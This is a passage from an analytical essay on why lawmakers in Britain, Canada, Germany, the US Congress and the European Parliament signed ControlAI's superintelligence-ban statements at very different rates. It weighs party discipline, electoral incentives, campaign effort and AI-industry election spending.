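The campaigns also had very different staff sizes. According to lgonza, about three people worked on the British parliament, which makes a little over three briefings per person per month. Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada, averaged 13 briefings a month. He also won more signatures per month of work than the British staff (3.7 against 2.6) if the Bloc counts in full, but fewer (1.4) if it counts as one signature. These averages ignore the time that the British staff spent on debates, amendments and drafting.

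### What the signers agreed to

The texts commit their signers to different things. From the least binding to the most, they are:

1. **The British campaign statement.** Signers want the government to keep a promise it has already made to regulate the most powerful AI.
2. **FLI's October 2025 letter.** Signers call for a prohibition until two conditions are met, but do not ask any particular government to act.
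3. **The Canadian statement, and presumably the German one.** Signers want their own government to negotiate an international ban, without necessarily supporting a new law at home.
4. **The British letter of September 2026.** Signers want the prime minister to support a specific bill, with penalties of up to life in prison, and to seek a global agreement.
5. **The American ban bill.** Sponsors take responsibility for every clause of a proposed law.

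The gap between the last two is larger than it looks. Signers of the British letter backed somebody else's bill, and bills of that kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The American bill is also unlikely to pass, but its sponsors will have to defend its details to voters and donors. The Standard reports that the House bill would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system that used at least 10^25 computing operations until the new department was ready. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded that limit. Some offenders could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

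The ranking describes the texts, and people who sign the same text can want different things. Alex Sobel, who signed the British statement, argued on LabourList in December 2025 that Parliament should make pursuing superintelligence illegal. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who also signed it, has milder aims. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she said that success for her would be "serious and significant investment" in British AI, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and some guardrails. A count of British signatories doesn't show this difference.

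### Is a cosponsor like a signatory?

The three American sponsors and 93 British signatories did not answer the same question, so comparing their numbers directly is misleading. Both groups gave their names publicly and voluntarily, and campaigners want both kinds of support, but few members of Congress cosponsor AI bills of any kind. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would only require federal approval before release, yet its cosponsors came from just two states, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Each state has two senators, so the bill had at most four cosponsors besides Josh Hawley. The Frontier Act, also milder than a ban, had six sponsors.

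A fairer comparison is between American sponsors and British MPs who also put their names to legislation. In March 2026, 11 MPs, or 1.7% of the House of Commons, cosponsored the amendment on emergency shutdown powers that Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help, lgonza reports. The two representatives who sponsored the ban bill, Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari, were 0.5% of the US House. On this measure, the British rate is less than 4 times the American rate, rather than about 11 times. The amendment was also milder than the American bill because it would not have outlawed anything.

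Congress can have the higher sign-on rate when letters are counted. In September, 107 House Democrats, a fifth of Congress, signed a letter asking for votes on AI safeguards. That is about three times the share of Westminster that signed ControlAI's statement. Both groups wanted binding rules, but the Democrats did not have to endorse any statement about superintelligence. They also signed days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, whereas most of the British had signed in calmer months.

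### The forum assessment

The only detailed comparison of ControlAI's recruitment with that of other campaigns is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. They compared the British campaign with eight others, ranging from a Greenpeace voter drive to the campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union. They looked at how many people signed, how long it took, how many staff worked on it and what advantages the organisers had at the start. They concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient they had found in recent British politics, and that it deserved more funding.

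The assessment declares its authors' links to ControlAI, through Torchbearer Community, as an obvious potential conflict of interest. Its data also come from ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, its website and conversations with its staff. The assessment was published openly so that others could criticise it, and it includes enough numbers for a reader to check the main claim.

ControlAI has gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, the campaign considered its closest match, but the two have recruited MPs at about the same rate. Zero Hour has campaigned since 2020 for a climate and nature bill and won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. That is 45 parliamentarians a year, against 94 for ControlAI, whose total includes devolved members and many peers. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year, and Zero Hour also averaged 35.

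Two of the other campaigns recruited MPs much faster:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

The Big Ask had between 10 and 20 people working on Parliament, and its MPs only had to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition. The People's Pledge had a popular cause, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject, at a time when only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Given that start, matching Zero Hour's rate among MPs is impressive. But the paper also says that ControlAI had fewer resources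 than any comparable campaign, while estimating that Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, against ControlAI's three.

The paper also rates ControlAI's request as a "high" level of commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. This seems generous, because ControlAI asked lawmakers to hold the government to a promise, while Zero Hour asked them to back a bill. The paper then compares the mistaken 8.9% with the 6.8% of British local councillors who signed a pledge organised by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign in two months. The corrected Westminster rate of 6.6% puts ControlAI slightly behind that pledge.

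Recruitment may have slowed since then. At its earlier average of almost eight signatories a month, ControlAI would have had more than 140 by the end of July, but Ahmed reported "more than 125" on 30 July. He may have used an old figure, because ControlAI does not always keep its published numbers up to date. Its own list has 120 names, fewer than lgonza counted.

lgonza's method cannot say much about other countries. All eight comparators are British, and the authors left out Canada, Germany and the United States because those campaigns were at an earlier stage. A similar study of Canada would need Canadian campaigns as comparators, including some that won a party's endorsement.

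### Which comparisons hold up

British lawmakers were more likely than Canadian ones to sign after a briefing, and this holds under every correction. The crude British rate is 78%, or 48.5% when lawmakers who were already willing are left out, while the highest Canadian estimate is 30%. ControlAI's request to Canadian lawmakers was more demanding, so the difference does not show that British lawmakers were more worried about superintelligence.

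The best British measure of support for a ban is the September letter, which more than 70 MPs and peers signed, or about 5% of Westminster. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Canada's rate is higher, at 7.4%, if the Bloc's signature counts for all its members, but lower, at 2.9%, if it counts as one. The summer's incidents probably raised the British total, since they happened after the Canadians signed and before the British did.

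The gap between these two parliaments and the Bundestag is too large for counting errors to explain. ControlAI would need about 42 German signatories to match its Westminster rate, and the only known count includes one. But that count dates from three months after the group joined the German lobby register, and comes from a page that still contained text meant for Canada. It also leaves out politicians who take strong positions without signing anything, such as Konstantin von Notz of the Greens, who called for a moratorium in a guest article.

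The European Parliament's sign-on rate is even weaker evidence of its members' views, because nobody appears to have asked them individually to support a ban. At a meeting in Brussels, Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, asked members to support a pause in the development of superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. One member, Ondřej Kolář, warned that "something terrible might happen" if lawmakers did not regulate the pace of development. The article is evidence that some members are worried, but not of how many would sign.

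The figure of three for Congress is a minimum because no full list of cosponsors is available. It also gives every name equal weight, although some lawmakers have much more influence over a bill than others. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Ansari sits on two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee. That committee has the House version of the ban, and her party will control the committee from January 2027.

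## Why do lawmakers sign more readily in some political systems than in others?

Lawmakers have signed most often where ControlAI met many of them in person and asked for a modest commitment. That probably explains most of the gap between about 7% in the British and Canadian parliaments and under 1% in the US Congress, the Bundestag and the European Parliament. Political systems matter too, mainly because they affect how easily campaigners can reach lawmakers and what lawmakers risk by signing. The rival explanations lead to different predictions, but there are too few signatories to test some of them properly.

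| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Unelected upper houses | Members who never face voters sign more often than elected ones |
| Party discipline | Members sign rarely, or all together once their party decides |
| Government or opposition | Ministers do not sign, and the government's backbenchers sign less than the opposition |
| Electoral rules | Members who need a personal following sign more |
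| Staff | Members sign less where aides decide whom they meet |
| Usual way of taking a position | Members sign more where signing colleagues' motions is routine |
| Industry and money | Members sign less where AI companies have their offices or spend on elections |
| Rivalry with China | Members of Congress sign less than lawmakers in countries outside the race |
| Existing law | Members sign less where strict AI rules already apply |
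| Campaign effort | Signatures rise with the number of lawmakers briefed and the time spent |

### What a signature is for

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in 1974 that much of what members of Congress do makes sense if they care only about re-election. One way to seek re-election is position-taking, or publicly stating a view that voters will like, whether or not a law follows. Signing a campaign statement looks like a good example, because the lawmaker gets credit immediately without having to deliver anything.

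*Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (2005) examined the positions that members of Congress take outside recorded votes. Members can hardly avoid voting but can choose whether to speak up, so the study looked at both who took a position and which side they chose. Members' constituencies strongly influenced both choices, while parties had more influence over recorded votes. Signatures should therefore provide information about lawmakers that party-line votes do not.

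British MPs have long been able to sign early day motions, which are similar to campaign statements. An MP submits a motion without a date for debate, and colleagues add their names. The House debates very few of these, but they let MPs record an opinion and show how much support it has. According to UK Parliament's *What are Early day motions?*, six or seven in an average session get more than 200 signatures. Parliament has also claimed that most get only one or two, but a politics lecturer questioned that claim in PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now*.

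*Estimating Ideal Points in the British House of Commons* (Kellermann, 2012) uses these signatures to estimate MPs' ideological positions. Estimates based on votes were implausible because parties vote together and opposition parties often vote tactically. The paper's statistical model, which treats a signature as the result of an MP's own preferences and the drawbacks of signing, gave estimates that looked more believable. The same two factors apply to ControlAI's lists, so a lawmaker missing from a list may disagree with the text or may simply see too many drawbacks to signing.

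In a second article, *Sponsoring Early Day Motions in the British House of Commons* (2013), Kellermann found that MPs who sponsored more motions did better at elections, and that MPs in competitive seats introduced more of them. The motions may not have caused the better results, since energetic MPs probably do more of everything. A later study, *The logic of parliamentary action*, gives another reason to doubt that sponsoring motions wins votes. After the 2016 referendum, MPs who supported leaving the European Union but represented areas that had voted to stay sponsored more motions, yet were more likely to lose their seats in 2017.

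Many British MPs were already used to lending their names to causes with little effort, which helps to explain ControlAI's success in Britain. They do this by signing early day motions (EDMs), which some MPs think is worthless. In *Why I don't sign EDMs*, the Labour MP Derek Twigg tells constituents that the motions have no effect and that signing one takes "virtually no effort". Canadian MPs have nothing quite like the EDM, and they were less likely to sign after a briefing.

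In Congress, members usually add their names to a bill. *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (Kessler and Krehbiel, 1996) compared two explanations for this, that members are taking an easy position for voters to see or that they are signalling to colleagues that a bill deserves support. The timing of cosponsorship in the House of 1993–94 fitted the second explanation better. Members at the ideological extremes tended to sign first, and the difference between them and moderates shrank over a bill's life.

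For *Position Taking and Cosponsorship in the U.S. House*, Koger (2003) interviewed members and their staff and found that members cosponsored bills both to send a message to the leaders who decide which bills advance and to take a position for constituents. His statistical analysis showed that cosponsorship varied with a member's electoral circumstances, position in the House and size of state. Cosponsoring the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act therefore means more than signing a British statement, because it signals to party leaders that the member wants Congress to act on the bill.

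### Do unelected members sign more?

Members of the House of Lords and the Canadian Senate never face an election, so they can support an unfamiliar cause without worrying about voters. But Mayhew's theory predicts that they would be less likely to sign, because taking a public position wins them no votes.

The British figures support neither prediction. By lgonza's count, the 93 Westminster signatories split almost equally between the two houses. That is about 7.1% of the 650 MPs and, if the Lords has about 750 members, about 6.3% of peers, so being unelected made little difference. Nearly half of the signatories were unelected, so the wish for re-election cannot be the main reason people signed. Even among elected members, pressure from constituents seems to have mattered little, since lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British supporters produced only five to ten signatures.

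In Canada, senators are overrepresented among the people who have signed as individuals, but only by about one person, which could be due to chance. As of 3 June 2026, four of the 12 signatories were senators (33%), while senators hold 105 of the 448 seats in Parliament (23%). Twelve names drawn at random from all 448 would include about three senators on average, and four or more in about 30% of draws.

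The result also depends on whom one counts. With the 21 members of the Bloc Québécois, senators were only 12% of the supporters, well below their share of seats. Without the Bloc but with the three senators who joined by 19 June, they were 7 of 15, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 19 June is just the date of the latest record and a few more MPs would have changed the result. Samuel Buteau, who ran the campaign, may also have met more senators than their share of seats would suggest. Canada's public lobbying reports could show whether he did, because they name the people he met.

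### Ministers and party discipline

The ControlAI page lists each Canadian supporter's party or Senate group but not their government posts. None of the 12 appears to have been a serving minister, though all three Liberals were former ministers. One of them, Steven Guilbeault, had left the cabinet only in November 2025, in protest at a pipeline agreement with Alberta.

Ministers in Britain and Canada must publicly support government policy or resign, so they could hardly sign a text asking the government to change course. An encyclopaedia article, *Early day motion*, mentions a similar custom for British motions, which ministers, party whips and ministers' parliamentary aides do not normally sign. This effect almost certainly exists, but the Canadian list, with 12 names, is too short to confirm it. Mark Carney's ministry had just under 40 members when he formed it in 2025, so a random draw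 of 12 parliamentarians would contain about one of them, and about a third of such draws would contain none.

The rule cannot explain the differences between countries either. More than 100 British parliamentarians hold government posts, but excluding 120 people from the count would raise Westminster's signing rate only from 6.6% to about 7.3%. Members of Congress cannot serve in the president's cabinet, so if the rule explained the differences, Congress would have the highest rate.

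Backbenchers in governing parties have been fairly willing to sign. In Canada, based on the 2025 election results, 3 of 169 Liberal MPs signed (1.8%), compared with 4 of 144 Conservatives (2.8%). One more Liberal signature would have closed most of the gap. Alex Sobel, who drafted the British amendment on emergency shutdown powers, belongs to the governing Labour Party, and the only named German supporter, Matthias Mieves, also belongs to a governing party. The British statement was easy for Labour members to accept because it asked ministers only to keep a promise they had already made.

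Party discipline has had more influence, in two ways. British and Canadian MPs rarely vote against their party on a major bill, but signing a statement is not a vote, so loyal backbenchers can take an independent position at little risk. Discipline can also lead a whole party to sign at once, as with the Bloc Québécois.

Individual members can do much less on their own in the Bundestag, where introducing a bill or motion requires the backing of a parliamentary group or 5% of members (32 people). Members normally settle on a position within their group, as the Greens did when their motion omitted the moratorium that Konstantin von Notz had proposed. A campaign that recruits members one at a time is poorly suited to this system, but it could advance quickly by persuading a group. If all 85 Greens supported ControlAI's statement, as the Bloc did in Canada, the share of Bundestag members supporting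 it would rise from 0.2% to nearly 14%, about twice the share at Westminster.

### Personal reputations

Carey and Shugart (1995), in *Incentives to Cultivate a Personal Vote*, explained why some electoral rules lead politicians to work harder on their own reputation than on their party's. Personal reputation matters more when party leaders do not control who gets on the ballot or in what order, when candidates win on their own votes instead of a total shared with party colleagues, and when voters choose one candidate from within a party. They ranked electoral systems by these incentives but did not measure how politicians behave.

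By this reasoning, American members should be the most willing to take public positions, because voters choose the candidates in primary elections. German members should be the least willing, because many enter the Bundestag from a party list whose order voters cannot change, and the vote for the party decides how many seats it gets. British and Canadian MPs should fall in between, because their parties choose the candidates but each MP needs the votes of a single district. The theory correctly predicts that British and Canadian MPs sign more readily than German members, but it fails for Congress, where only three members are known to support the ban bill.

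Collecting signatures works better for milder requests, such as the letter on AI safeguards that 107 House Democrats signed. American state lawmakers also sign letters readily. When Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, 260 of them asked the Senate to remove it, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. That is about 3.5% of the roughly 7,400 state legislators, and they were defending their own powers.

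American politicians are willing to sign public texts about AI, so the small number supporting the ban probably has more to do with the ban itself than with a reluctance to sign. Few voters choose a candidate because of superintelligence, so a politician who supports a ban gains little for the risk. Concern for their reputation may even keep politicians away, because opponents could attack them for backing a bill with 20-year prison terms.

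### Access and effort

ControlAI has had much more trouble meeting lawmakers in Washington than in Canada. By lgonza's figures, each employee in Washington briefed about 1.7 members of Congress a month, against about 11 lawmakers a month in Canada. Including meetings with congressional offices raises the American figure to about 10. Staff held meetings at roughly the same pace in both countries, but most of the American meetings were with aides.

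Members of Congress have much larger offices than other lawmakers. A member of the US House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, while a British MP usually has a handful and many peers have none. An aide who is convinced by a briefing may still not pass it on to the member, or may decide that the subject is politically risky. It is not clear whether members who hear the argument directly would sign at the British rate, because ControlAI has published no American statement for them to sign.

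Campaigning effort explains the order of the national totals quite well. ControlAI has briefed far more politicians in Britain and Canada than anywhere else, and those two countries also have by far the most signatories. In March, ControlAI reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers, and that the combined number briefed in Canada and Germany had doubled in two months, from about 50 to more than 100. But Germany still had only one signatory in April.

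The number of meetings matters more than the length of the campaign. ControlAI began its American campaign in mid-2025, before its Canadian one, but reached far fewer lawmakers in the United States. It also did not choose countries at random. If its staff put more time into the places where lawmakers agreed to meet them, some of the apparent effect of their effort is due to easier access.

Meetings also cannot explain why British politicians were more likely than Canadian ones to sign after a briefing. But the British had longer to decide and were asked to sign a milder text. Those differences could account for the whole gap, so Britain's political system may not have contributed to it.

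### Where the companies are

A desire to protect local AI companies does not explain why Germany has far fewer signatories than Britain, since Germany has none of the leading companies and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. In Canada, about three-quarters of supporters represent Quebec, which is home to Mila and is one of the world's best-known centres of AI research.

The AI industry in Britain has focused on ministers rather than backbenchers. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. In the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. Ministers meet companies as part of their job, so this does not prove undue influence. But it may help explain how ControlAI won over so many parliamentarians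 without changing the government's mind.

In the United States, members from the industry's home state have mostly led the milder efforts. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, both Californians, introduced the two main bills for emergency powers with a colleague from another state. Sam Liccardo, who organised the letter from 107 Democrats, and Ro Khanna, who wants kill switches, are also Californians. The known supporters of the ban come from Vermont, Texas and Arizona. This fits the idea that living near the industry makes members prefer regulation to prohibition, but California holds about one in eight House seats, so many of the most active members would come from there anyway.

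### Election spending

American AI companies and their backers also spend on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces their method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and helped potential allies in both parties.

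The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI investors. Public First, which supports stricter rules, was set up some months later to oppose it. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge, including $21.3 million on one Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost that race in June 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported slightly higher spending on the race, with $8 million from Leading the Future to defeat him and $15 million from Public First to support him.

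| Group | Spending on the 2026 elections | Results in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won |
| Fairshake (cryptocurrency) | $166 million | Not reported |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Not reported |

Leading the Future's better results are weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some with little record on AI. Darline Graham, the Republican it backed for the Senate in South Carolina, lost even though it spent more than $4.1 million on her. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that the AI and data-centre industry had made a last-minute effort to save her.

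The attacks on Bores may have led some members of Congress to keep quiet about AI. That explanation would not apply in Britain or Canada, where the law limits what outside groups can spend on elections. But Bores lost with almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so nobody can tell how much the attacks hurt him. Three months after his loss, 107 House Democrats still asked for binding safeguards.

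The industry's money also became less threatening over the year. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future under pressure from OpenAI employees, NDTV Profit reported. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, also said he would not give again. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thought lawmakers would now be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the money.

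Campaign money probably discourages a ban more than it discourages regulation. A member who calls for safety rules may lose Leading the Future's support but gain Public First's. A member who wants to prohibit superintelligence cannot count on either, since Amodei, Public First's best-known donor, opposes stopping AI development. Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari could ignore this because Sanders does not face voters again until 2030 and the other two represent safe Democratic districts. The three may have signed first because money deters members in competitive seats, or simply because left-wing members tend to be the first to sign a left-wing bill, as Kessler and Krehbiel's findings suggest.

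### China and existing law

Rivalry with China should matter most in the United States, whose companies lead the AI race. abramdemski describes talking to two American state politicians about AI, one of whom "seemed quite sane" while the other worried about winning the race. Speaker Mike Johnson cited the same worry in opposing a moratorium.

Two Conservative MPs on the Canadian ethics committee had similar doubts, but four of their party colleagues later signed the statement, which largely avoids the problem by asking for an international agreement. Sanders made a similar case in an interview quoted by the Los Angeles Times, pointing out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with a communist. But his bill would restrict American companies whether or not China agreed. Members of Congress who fear China might sign a call for a treaty, but no campaign appears to have asked them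 for that alone.

The AI Act may explain some of the caution in Germany and the European Parliament, where lawmakers can say that Europe has already regulated the most powerful models. But if a lack of law made lawmakers sign, the United States should rank near the top for signatures. It has no general federal law on AI safety, and the process President Trump created in June 2026 for developers to share models with the government before release is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Mieves also signed despite the Act. A fair test would need similar campaigns in several EU countries, to see whether Germany is unusual or typical.

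### Why one party in Washington and several in Ottawa?

The known supporters of the American ban are two Democrats and an independent who sits with them, while the Canadian list includes Liberals, Conservatives, the Bloc and senators from several groups. But three names are a small sample, and cosponsors usually come from the sponsors' own circle, so a bill that began with the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus would attract progressives first. The Canadian list is also narrower than it looks, since about two-thirds of its supporters come from one party and none are New Democrats or Greens.

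The difference is probably real, though, and the main reason is what each group signed. Sanders and Casar proposed a new federal department, prison sentences and a pause on advanced AI, which would put off Republicans who dislike government regulation even if they feared superintelligence. In its Canadian statement, ControlAI asks for one international agreement, which Godin and Wagantall, both Conservatives, could support without accepting Guilbeault's views on anything else. The organisers also differed. ControlAI approaches every party and keeps out of other disputes, whereas Sanders is one of the best-known left-wing politicians in the United States.

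Most Republican voters favoured the Sanders–Casar proposal when Data for Progress described it to them, so they are not the obstacle. Republican lawmakers also back some AI legislation. According to Reason, Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 with Dick Durbin, a Democrat, that would let parents and other consumers sue the makers of harmful AI products. According to Legisletter, his separate bill with Richard Blumenthal on testing advanced models has a cosponsor from Tennessee, whose senators are both Republicans. Over recent decades the parties have moved apart much more in their votes than in the bills their members cosponsor.

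Republicans seem better placed than Democrats to support a ban on developing a technology. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* found that Republican bills tend to regulate how companies develop and release language models, while Democratic bills more often punish people who misuse them. The libertarian magazine disapproves of both approaches, so it had no reason to favor either party.

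Trump is a more likely explanation. Because he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, a Republican who supported a ban would be contradicting the party's leader and could face a primary challenge. Canadian Conservatives didn't have this problem when they signed in June, because the subject had hardly become a party issue in Canada. Republicans outside Congress have been freer to join in. In September, for example, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon attended the same AI conference as Sanders.

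The 2025 letter from state lawmakers is the best evidence that Republicans will sign a text about AI when they have a strong reason. It opposed part of a budget bill that Trump wanted Congress to pass, and 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent signed it.
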